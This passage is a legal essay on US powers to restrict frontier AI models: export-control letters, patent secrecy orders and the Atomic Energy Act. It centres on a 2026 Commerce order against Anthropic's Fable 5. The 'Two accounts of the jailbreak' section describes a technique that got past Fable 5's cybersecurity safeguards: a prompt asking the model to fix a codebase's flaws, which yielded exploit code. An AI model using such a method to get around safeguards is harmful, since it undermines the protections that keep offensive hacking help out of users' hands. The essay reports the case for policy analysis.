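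The regulations don't cover published software and information, so a developer that lets anyone download its weights is largely free of export controls on them. The essay suggests that this exclusion might also have exempted Anthropic, but that seems doubtful, because Anthropic has sold access to its models and never published their weights.

Commerce can also control what Americans do even when no item crosses a border. A US person needs a license to "support", including through services or employment, certain foreign activities, chiefly work on weapons of mass destruction and the work of military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. In October 2022 Commerce used this power to stop Americans from helping to make advanced chips in China without a license. The rule does not cover services to foreigners in general, but it may be the firmest legal basis for cutting off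 a foreign military intelligence agency from an AI developer's models, because it applies to services whether or not access to a model is an export.

### Is-informed letters

Commerce normally changes its controls by publishing a rule, often after inviting comments. It can act much faster through an is-informed letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a license for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that these letters have been used fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often as a first step toward a public rule. Nvidia received one in 2025.

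The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval. Kessler confirmed that the Anthropic letter had no interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026). A company that ignores such a letter risks large civil penalties and, if the violation is willful, the same criminal penalties as under sanctions law.

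### The 2025 rule on weights

Commerce first put model weights on its control list in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The AI Diffusion Rule, which also restricted chip exports, created entry 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more arithmetic operations. Exporting such weights to any country would require a license, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies. Published weights were exempt, however powerful the model.

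Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On May 13 the Trump administration said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and announced that it would rescind it and not enforce it in the meantime. The formal rescission did not come until mid-November 2026, as part of a chip rule, the law firm Wiley reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The entry for weights therefore formally remained in place through the summer of 2026, but Commerce did not rely on it against Anthropic.

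### The June 12 letter

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They shared one underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, had stronger safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work.

On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official told Axios that the government spent hours early Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without further details.

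The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a license before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, to any destination or to any foreign person "wherever located". It expressly included deemed exports, so the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It applied until further notice, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

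On its face, the order did not restrict American users. But Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would have to disable both models for everyone to comply. It later explained that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m., while older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

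Lutnick gave two legal grounds. One was a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The other was a regulation that allows is-informed letters when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

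Both grounds have gaps. The first section allows Commerce to impose interim controls by informing a single company, but only on a technology the government has identified through an interagency process with public notice. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process. Kessler later answered that no interagency review was necessary. That may be right for ordinary is-informed letters, but it is hard to reconcile with this section. The government could perhaps point to a 2018 notice in which Commerce asked for comments on AI as a possible emerging technology.

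The military intelligence ground fits the danger better, since a model that is good at hacking would interest foreign spies. But the regulation names particular countries, while the letter covered all foreigners, including Canadians. Commerce would probably answer that anyone can pass on what a model produces, so a ban limited to China and Russia would be easy to evade. But that argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost anything that moves over the internet. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using the regulation this way.

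### Two accounts of the jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers found one in Fable 5, but they disagree about how much it unlocked and how Anthropic reacted.

The government's fullest account came from officials who spoke to reporters. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, they described a workaround that gave users of Anthropic's public model the full hacking abilities of its more advanced one. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, called the result the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to the officials, a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the problem, and Anthropic refused their request to fix it or withdraw the model. Officials had also told the company that Fable 5 would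 be the first test of the president's new executive order on AI security. They saw the export controls as a last resort against a company they felt was not taking the problem seriously.

Anthropic replied on June 12 that the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said this had exposed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. People close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything or had been hard to reach. One told Axios that the company had notified the government of the planned release several times and heard no objection.

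Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30 after two weeks of joint review, disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability, which the first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic then gave the same task to other models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. The company concluded that the jailbreak gave access only to routine defensive work that its safeguards blocked as a precaution.

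Anthropic's account is easier to check because the company named the models and tasks, while the government does not seem to have published any technical findings. Anthropic's account also has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of line with the research. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

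But Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, and most of the signatories had probably not seen the report. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows that the particular output was harmless, but officials may have feared that a method that got past the safeguards once could be developed into something worse. Anthropic has acknowledged that probably no model can fully resist jailbreaks. The public evidence supports the company's view of what Amazon demonstrated. It is less clear whether officials acted unreasonably on a Friday afternoon, with several companies calling them and no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was.

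### How access came back

Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on June 15, and talks continued through the month. On June 26 Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5, which had more safeguards than Mythos 5, remained under the full restrictions, so for four days Anthropic's foreign employees could legally use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5.

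Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also wrongly blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic reported that Commerce's AI testing center had examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

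In the June 30 letter, Lutnick recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic promised more in its own announcement. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it said it would give government testers access to the model and its safeguards before a broad release. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, assign staff to work with government evaluators, and provide computing capacity for joint research. Some of this work had already been going on for almost two years.

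Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the letter set no criteria for reinstating it and gave the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The precise terms of the commitments remain undisclosed.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer based in the US with programmers in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". The government withdrew the order a week later, which probably gave Legion most of what it had asked for. No court appears to have ruled on whether the order was lawful.

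### Weights

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) separates three things Commerce might claim to control: the weights, the dangerous content a model can produce, and any use of the running model. The weights fit the law best, because a foreign laboratory with a copy has the technology itself. A court would probably uphold a Commerce order forbidding a developer to send its weights to a data center abroad. The absence of weights from the control list would not matter much, because an is-informed letter can cover an unlisted item.

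Such a control would affect foreign staff but hardly affect ordinary customers, who never receive the weights. A developer would need a license before a researcher on a work visa could handle the weights of its best model, and Commerce could refuse or delay the license. Rozenshtein warns that this could shut out the people needed to fix the flaws that worry the government, and would over time make it harder to recruit abroad.

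A developer might still have a technical defense for giving foreign staff access to weights, because the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code. It could argue that weights are more like object code, because computers run them and people cannot usefully read them. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, however, access to weights probably is a release of technology. Commerce evidently agreed in 2025, when it classified weights under 4E091, where the "E" stands for technology. The government has the better argument, because the weights contain nearly everything of value in the model. Even if the defense succeeded, it would cover only staff in the United States, since sending object code abroad is still an export.

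### Dangerous outputs

A model's answer could itself be controlled technology. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user instructions required to develop a controlled hacking tool, Anthropic would arguably have exported that information, just as an engineer would by emailing it. Under this theory, it doesn't matter whether the user received the model, because the user clearly received the answer.

It is a weak basis for an order as broad as the June letter. Most of the models' answers have nothing to do with controlled products, and even a useful answer about a software flaw may not be "required" in the regulations' narrow sense. Lutnick also did not name any controlled product that the models would help develop. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that Commerce would be restricting answers that do not exist yet, which looks like the "potential access" that BIS does not count as a release.

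This theory more naturally supports a rule requiring filters on certain kinds of answers than a ban on the model. To justify a ban, Commerce would have to show that the filters did not work well enough. The case would then depend on the jailbreak, and the public evidence about it favors Anthropic.

### Remote use

The June letter relied on the weakest of the three theories, which is that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. A customer in Canada who sends a question to a server in the United States receives text but never receives the weights.

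BIS had taken the opposite view of cloud services for years. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026, it concluded that remote use of software on an American server was not an export if the user received no code or controlled technology. Software companies relied on those opinions when building their foreign business.

Commerce could argue in two ways that access to a model counts as an export. First, the act says an export "includes" sending an item abroad in any manner and releasing technology or source code to foreigners in the United States, and the word "includes" may leave room for other kinds of transfer. Second, Commerce could point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models. If a rival with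 enough access can copy much of what a model can do, providing that access begins to look like transferring the technology.

The second argument has some force against a customer who is distilling a model, but it does much less to justify banning a Canadian lawyer who uses Fable 5 to check contracts. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to working out a program's source code from its object code, which is slow and difficult but possible. The regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export just because the source code could be worked out from it.

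Sanctions law would partly avoid this problem because it covers services as well as exports, and the Treasury has already used it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But that law has its own limits, including an exemption for information.

### Attempts to close the gap

The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce the missing power. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a companion bill in December 2025. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and appears to still be there.

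The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in Congress, would let the Commerce Department regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the commerce secretary finds that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The foreign person could be inside the United States. Someone on a student visa in Chicago who used a controlled model on a server in Oregon would seem to meet the definition. Commerce would have to keep congressional committees informed about planned regulations but would not need their approval.

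The bill counts against the government's defense of the June letter, because the House would have had little reason to amend the 2018 act if it already covered remote access. Courts give limited weight to bills that have not become law, since legislators sometimes write them just to remove doubt. But this bill matches what BIS had been telling companies since 2009.

Commerce's latest rule also suggests that the gap is real. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced it in mid-November and attributed its text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule requires a license to export chips if the exporter knows that a foreign data center will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. The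 threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

This requirement applies to the export of the chips, which Commerce clearly has the power to control, not to the later sale of computing time. Wiley's lawyers read the rule as narrowing the old position on cloud services without abandoning it. The rule also does not settle Commerce's position on access to models. No further letter to an AI developer and no general rule on access to models seem to have become public since July.

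Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could write a control list entry by putting models above some technical threshold in a temporary category for newly controlled items. Developers would then at least know in advance which models the government worried about. But the entry would only define the controlled item, and Commerce would still have to answer the argument that customers never receive the model.

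### How much the power can achieve

Commerce can clearly use export controls to keep weights inside the country, to keep foreign staff away from them, and to stop specific dealings with foreign military intelligence. In practice, the government went much further with its June letter to one company. It shut down a commercial product for hundreds of millions of people within hours and owed nobody compensation.

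A similar letter might have a different effect next time. HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the episode so that it could collect information on users' citizenship. If the company could reliably tell Americans from foreigners, it could keep serving the Americans. Users at business customers would be harder to separate. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that a restricted model may be built into a company's sales or coding software, where foreign employees use it without knowing.

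The act does not let Commerce take title to a model, demand a copy of the weights, order engineers to work for the government, or stop Americans from using a model inside the United States. Commerce can, however, offer to lift a restriction in return for promises. Anthropic's commitments on early access and reporting went well beyond what Commerce could plainly have ordered under the act. But the company wanted closer cooperation with the government anyway, so it is hard to say how much the letter added. Kessler described the letter's effect on other developers when he told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary review process in the president's June order.

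Those tools are also weak against a developer that wants to publish its weights, because Commerce cannot recall weights once they are public. To prevent publication, the government would need a power to restrict disclosure, such as the one Congress gave it over inventions described in patent applications.

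## Secrecy orders on patent applications

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret, even if a private company developed it entirely with its own money. To get a patent, an inventor must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, and the Patent Office publishes the description. A patent on a new weapon would therefore show foreign armies how to build it. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, traces secrecy orders to the First World War and explains that the 1951 act extended a wartime practice into peacetime.

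### From application to order

The process starts when a company files a patent application with the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). *Secrecy Orders* (2022), a chapter of the USPTO manual, includes even provisional applications, which are inexpensive filings that hold a filing date for a year.

Staff at the patent office compare applications with a classified list of sensitive technologies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* page links to a 1971 version, which covered solar generators and inflatable boats as well as chemical weapons agents. The government also released a 2009 version, but blacked out nearly everything below the main headings.

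If publication might harm national security, the patent office shows the application to the defense agencies, which include the Defense Department, the Energy Department and any other agency the president has designated, such as Homeland Security. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* chapter, if the head of one of these agencies believes that publication "would be detrimental to the national security", the commissioner of patents must order the invention kept secret and withhold the patent.

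If the government has a property interest in the invention, the agency needs to believe only that publication "might" be harmful. This lower standard could apply to inventions a developer makes under a federal research contract, because the government usually keeps at least a license to them.

The owner can ask the office to lift the order and can appeal to the secretary of commerce. Nestor considers success unlikely because the owner may never learn what the agency objected to. Examiners with security clearances still judge whether the invention deserves a patent, according to USPTO's *Examination of Secrecy Order Cases* (2013), but the office won't grant one while the order is in effect.

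### Grades of order

The Patent Office issues three grades of order, which it described in a November 2025 notice in the Federal Register (2025).

- A "Secrecy Order and Permit for Foreign Filing in Certain Countries" is mainly an export restriction. The owner can still share the invention for legitimate business purposes at home and apply for patents in certain friendly countries.
- A "Secrecy Order and Permit for Disclosing Classified Information" makes the owner treat the technical data like any other classified material.
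- A "General Secrecy Order" covers cases that fit neither of the others, and it is the usual grade for private inventors. Its standard wording forbids telling anyone who did not already know about the invention, including the owner's own employees, and extends to details that the application left out.

### Duration, foreign filing and penalties

An order lasts one year, and the agency can renew it every year by finding that the national interest still requires it. An order in force during a war lasts until a year after the fighting ends, and one in force during a national emergency lasts until six months after the emergency ends. Orders stayed in force until 1979 under the national emergency President Truman declared during the Korean War.

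The Patent Office's 2025 notice describes yearly renewals of secrecy orders, so the office apparently doesn't read the Invention Secrecy Act as making orders open-ended during the many national emergencies now in force. The likely reason is that the National Emergencies Act requires the president to name the statutory powers to be used in an emergency. The difference may matter little to an invention's owner, since agencies can renew orders indefinitely. One application for an encoding machine, filed in 1936, became a patent in 2000.

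An inventor can't avoid a secrecy order by filing abroad. Until six months after the US filing, the same chapter, in the 2017 edition of the U.S. Code, requires a license to seek a foreign patent on an invention made in the United States. An inventor who files abroad without one can lose the right to a US patent. If the invention is under a secrecy order, the agency that requested the order must also agree to the license.

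Willfully violating an order is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison and, under the act's terms, a fine of up to $10,000. The fine would be negligible for a large developer, but its researchers would take the prison term seriously. The Patent Office can also treat the application as abandoned, and the owner then forfeits every claim against the government based on the invention.

### How often agencies use the power

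The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* table reproduces the Patent Office's figures. Its last column counts "John Doe" orders, which apply to private inventors rather than government employees or contractors.

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Rescinded | New "John Doe" orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
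| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

The jump in 2024 came mostly from the Navy, with 168 new orders, and the Air Force, with 113. It may have been temporary, since *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, an essay on bikepaths.vercel.app, reports 102 new orders and 30 rescissions in fiscal 2025. Those numbers fit the total of 6,543 orders in force given in *Your patent sucks*, a video on secrecy orders that also reports 18 new John Doe orders. Neither the essay nor the video is an official source.

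Private inventors received a much larger share of new secrecy orders in other periods. They received 43 of 85 in fiscal 2018, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018), and 506 of 774 in 1991, when the inventions included software and semiconductors.

### The encryption orders of 1978

In the spring of 1978, the Patent Office issued secrecy orders on two encryption inventions at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA). One was a cipher device that George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied to patent. The other was the Phasorphone, designed by Carl Nicolai and three partners, which scrambled voices so that eavesdroppers could not follow a call.

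Davida's university protested, and the government lifted the secrecy order on his application within about two months. Nicolai's group took its complaint to the press, and the NSA dropped the order on its application in the autumn. No court ruled on either order. The inventors won through publicity, which they could seek without explaining how their devices worked.

The following year, the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, pointed out the act's main gap when he said that if the inventor had published in an academic journal instead, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order." Nestor argues that the gap has since widened. Under a patent reform that took effect in 2013, an inventor can publish anywhere in the world and still apply for an American patent within a year. But many other countries are much stricter about earlier publication, so an inventor who wants patents in Europe or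 China has a good reason to file before publishing and risk an order.

### Compensation

The government pays nothing when it issues an order. The owner can claim compensation from the time the office finds that the invention would otherwise qualify for a patent until six years after the patent issues. The claim can cover damage from the secrecy, the government's use of the invention, or both.

The owner of an invention under a secrecy order can claim compensation from the agency that asked for the order. If the owner and the agency can't agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers just compensation, and the owner can sue for the rest. An owner who skips the agency must wait for the patent and then sue in the Court of Federal Claims. In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), a federal appeals court in New York let an inventor's suit proceed while the order was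 still in force, with the trial closed to the public if that could protect the secret.

Applicants who seek compensation find it hard to prove a loss, because an invention that must be kept secret has no customers. A House committee concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real".

One couple did receive a settlement over a secrecy order. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic applied in 2007 for a patent on a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, and the government put the application under a secrecy order in 2009. They sued the Air Force in May 2014, seeking compensation and claiming that the order violated their right to free speech. A federal judge in Michigan dismissed the speech claim in September 2015 because the order was no longer in force. The couple settled that December, before the compensation claim reached trial, for a lump sum of $63,000,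 according to the agreement posted by the Federation of American Scientists.

### What an order would do to an AI developer

AI developers seek patents on training methods. In 2025 a Patent Office appeals panel decided that a Google DeepMind technique for training one model on several tasks in turn, without the model losing its earlier skills, was the kind of invention that patent law can protect.

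Suppose a developer applies for a patent on a method that halves the cost of training a large model. The Defense Department could find that publishing the method would help China catch up, and the Patent Office would then have to issue a secrecy order. Under a general order, the developer could not, without permission, publish the method, license it to another company or explain it to a newly hired engineer. If the method were in a code library open to hundreds of employees, the company would have to work out who already knew about it.

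The developer could probably keep using the method, because the act restricts disclosure and does not mention use. It could also sell access to models trained that way, since customers would learn almost nothing about the training. Withdrawing the application would probably not end the order, which covers the invention as well as the application.

A secrecy order would not bind a rival that had discovered the same method independently. AI laboratories often work on similar problems at the same time, so another company might publish the method while the first was still barred from disclosing it. The first company would then lose the credit and possibly the patent, and the government would only have delayed the method's publication.

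### When nobody has applied for a patent

Secrecy orders apply only to inventions in patent applications, and the act gives no agency the power to make a company apply. An agency can act only on harm from "the publication of an application" or "the granting of a patent", and the compensation clause covers applicants whose patents the Patent Office withholds. Locke (2019), a patent lawyer, notes that only inventors who seek American patent protection have to disclose their inventions to the office.

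Unpublished research and trade secrets are therefore outside the act, however dangerous they might be. Model weights are also outside it, because a patent protects a process, a machine or something similar, and an applicant can describe how a model works without submitting the billions of numbers inside it. If a developer had applied for a patent on the training method, the government might argue that the weights were an unpublished detail of the invention. That argument looks weak, because weights are a product of training and reveal little about how the developer carried it out. It would be stronger if the application covered the model's internal design, which anyone with the weights could study.

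A developer can easily avoid the act by keeping its best methods as trade secrets. It gives up little, since it would struggle to prove that a competitor had used a patented method inside a private data center. The act is more likely to affect a developer that routinely files many patent applications, or one whose university partner applies for a patent on joint work.

### Silence and use

The act doesn't let an agency take over an invention or make the owner supply code, weights, data or engineers. But agency staff read the application, which has to explain the method in usable detail, and the compensation scheme covers any use the government may make of what it learns. A separate statute authorizes the government to use a patented invention without the owner's permission. An agency that learned a training method this way would still need its own chips and researchers to use it.

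### Machine learning and the pause in code-breaking research

No secrecy order on a machine learning invention appears to be public. That is weak evidence that none exists, because orders usually come to light only after the government lifts them or an inventor sues. The Federation of American Scientists noted in 2018 that the current screening criteria were secret, so outsiders could not know the act's scope. "Computers" was one of the headings left visible on the 2009 list. Still, the John Doe figures are so low that private AI developers could have received very few orders. There were no John Doe orders in fiscal 2024, although that count excludes orders on developers working under government contracts.

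The government's response to AI research on encryption in 2026 shows how narrow the act is. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on December 6 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had told the NSA their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post the next day, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, reported that all three had paused, but VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had. Neither account mentions a secrecy order.

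The Invention Secrecy Act would have been little help in keeping a mathematical weakness in a cipher secret. Such a weakness is a discovery, which patent law generally does not protect, so a company that found one would have no reason to apply for a patent. According to The Jerusalem Post, the NSA was considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography, and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or how the government would impose them. To make such findings secret by law, the government would need a power that does not depend on a patent application, like the one the Atomic Energy Act provides for nuclear information.

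## Classification and the Atomic Energy Act

Officials classify most American secrets under an executive order that applies only to the government's own information. Nuclear secrets fall under a statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, whose wording also covers information that private parties develop on their own. Usually neither applies to an AI developer's research, because it is private and unrelated to nuclear weapons or nuclear fuel. The Act might, however, cover a model that could help design a nuclear weapon.

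### Ordinary classification

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, lets authorized officials classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, cryptology and scientific matters relating to national security. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. Basic scientific research cannot be classified unless it clearly relates to national security.

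The order defines "control" as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, so an agency can't bring a company's research under the order just by declaring that it controls the research. A training method that a developer worked out with its own money doesn't meet that definition, even if it might be useful to China.

A contract can change this. Suppose the Pentagon gives a developer secret files and pays for a version of its model trained on them. The adapted weights would probably be classified, because the developer made them for the government and someone might be able to extract the files' contents from them. The original weights would remain unclassified. Similarly, the NSA could classify its own report on a flaw in a commercial model, but that would not stop a developer that had found the same flaw independently from publishing it. Employees with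 security clearances, however, sign secrecy agreements that bind them personally.

### The nuclear monopoly

The first Atomic Energy Act, passed in 1946, created a five-member civilian commission to take over the Army's bomb program. It gave the commission title to all fissionable material in the country, including any produced later. Companies could run plants for the commission as contractors but could not own plants that made the material in quantity.

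The 1954 act ended much of this monopoly because the Eisenhower administration wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations. It let companies own reactors under a federal license and patent civilian inventions, but the government kept ownership of the fuel until Congress changed the law in 1964. Today the Energy Department handles nuclear secrecy, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian plants.

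The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is probably the closest American precedent for public ownership of a whole technology, but it is a poor guide to a takeover of AI. The government had paid for nearly all the nuclear work and had hardly any private industry to displace, whereas investors paid for the leading AI models. The government would owe those investors an enormous sum if it took ownership of the models.

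### Restricted Data

The 1954 act kept the secrecy rules. Its definition of Restricted Data, given on the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page, covers all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mostly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. The definition does not require the government to have produced the data. On this reading, a physicist who worked out a new bomb design at home would have created classified information without any official deciding to classify it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified".

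The Energy Department handles private information more cautiously. Only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy can decide that privately generated information is Restricted Data, according to the regulations in eCFR's *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*. They must make the decision in writing and can't delegate it. The department must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, according to the rules reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Title 10*. The notice need not give details, and it must protect both the private party's interests and national security.

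The same rules require officials to consider whether the information is already widely known, how much it would help someone build a weapon, and how much publishing it would contribute to public debate and economic growth. The department's classification director can't classify new information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. Officials also can't use classification to restrain competition or prevent embarrassment.

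The department seems to have publicly used this power over private information only once. Silex Systems, an Australian company, had developed a way to enrich uranium with lasers, and in June 2001 the department announced that certain details of the process were Restricted Data. The classification restricted who could see those details, but Silex still owned the technology and later licensed it to General Electric.

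Anyone who discloses Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign country can go to prison for life. If the person only had reason to believe the disclosure would have that effect, the maximum sentence is ten years. The attorney general can also ask a federal court for an injunction against someone who is about to violate the Atomic Energy Act.

### Weapons patents and licensed plants

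Nobody can patent an invention that is useful only in an atomic weapon. If the invention has other uses, a patent gives its owner no rights over its use in atomic weapons. Congress revoked existing patents to the same extent and promised their owners just compensation.

The act also requires anyone who makes an invention useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy to report it to the government within 180 days, unless the inventor applies for a patent in that time. An inventor who never applies for a patent can avoid the Invention Secrecy Act but must still report the invention under the Atomic Energy Act. If a developer's research agents found a cheaper way to enrich uranium, the developer would probably have to report it, though Congress was not thinking of inventions made by software.

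The act's strongest powers apply to nuclear material and plants. If Congress declares a war or a national emergency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend licenses, order the recapture of special nuclear material, and enter a licensed plant to recover the material or operate the plant. The government must pay just compensation for any damage. The national emergencies now in force do not trigger this power, because presidents declared them, and Congress has not declared a war since 1942.

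Under a separate section, the commission can act without an emergency. In cases of extreme importance to national security or public safety, it can recapture material or take over a plant before going through the usual procedures, but it must pay for using the plant. Neither section covers chips, weights or data centers, so an AI developer would be affected only indirectly, for instance if it bought electricity from a reactor the government took over.

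### *United States v. Progressive*

The government has gone to court once to stop a magazine from publishing Restricted Data that a private person had put together. In 1978 Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former Air Force pilot with little training in physics, set out to learn how a hydrogen bomb works. He wanted to show that secrecy about the bomb was keeping the public out of the debate over nuclear weapons. He read published material, visited weapons plants and interviewed experts, all without a clearance or access to classified documents.

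*The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to run his article in the spring of 1979, and an editor sent the draft to the Energy Department to check its accuracy. The department replied that the draft contained Restricted Data and offered to rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued in March. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order and then, on March 26, a preliminary injunction against publishing the disputed parts.

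The magazine argued that a diligent reader could find everything in the article in public sources. The government disputed this and argued that assembling scattered facts could itself create a danger. Warren found that the article contained important concepts that were not public. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb also requires a large industrial base, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner.

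The main precedent against an injunction was the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren said that case was different because the history was years old, the government had not shown a comparable danger, and no statute had authorized an injunction. The Atomic Energy Act authorized one in Morland's case. Warren also saw no reason why the public needed the technical details for an informed debate. He wrote that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously damage free speech, but wrongly ruling against the government could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

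The injunction lasted about six months. While it was in force, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report with similar information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory's library. The government had declassified the report by mistake and then put it there. The federal appeals court in Chicago heard the case on September 13. Three days later the *Madison Press Connection*, a local newspaper, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons. The letter contained much of the same material. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue.

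The appeals court therefore never ruled, and Warren's decision binds no other judge. It shows that a court may accept secrecy for privately assembled information when the subject is as dangerous as a hydrogen bomb and Congress has plainly authorized an injunction. But the injunction didn't keep the secret, because other people could assemble the same information as Morland had.

### Could a model's weights be Restricted Data?

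A capable model can also assemble scattered public facts, in minutes rather than the months Morland needed. If it wrote out a workable and previously unknown element of a bomb design, that text would fit the act's definition, even if the user were merely curious and nobody at the company had read it. The developer would probably not have committed a crime, because the act's serious penalties require intent or reason to believe that the disclosure would cause harm. That defense would weaken once the company's own tests showed that the model could produce such text.

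It is harder to say whether the weights themselves are "data concerning" weapon design. The act's definition of "design", as CustomsMobile reproduces it, includes plans, the information in them, and related research and development data. Government lawyers could argue that if the right prompt reliably produced a design, the weights must contain that design. They could compare the weights to an encrypted blueprint, which is still a blueprint even though reading it requires a key.

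The developer would answer that a general model's weights encode parts of nearly all its training data, unlike a blueprint, which covers one thing. The model might also be deriving a design rather than recalling one. Neither a physicist who could work out a bomb design nor a general physics program is Restricted Data.

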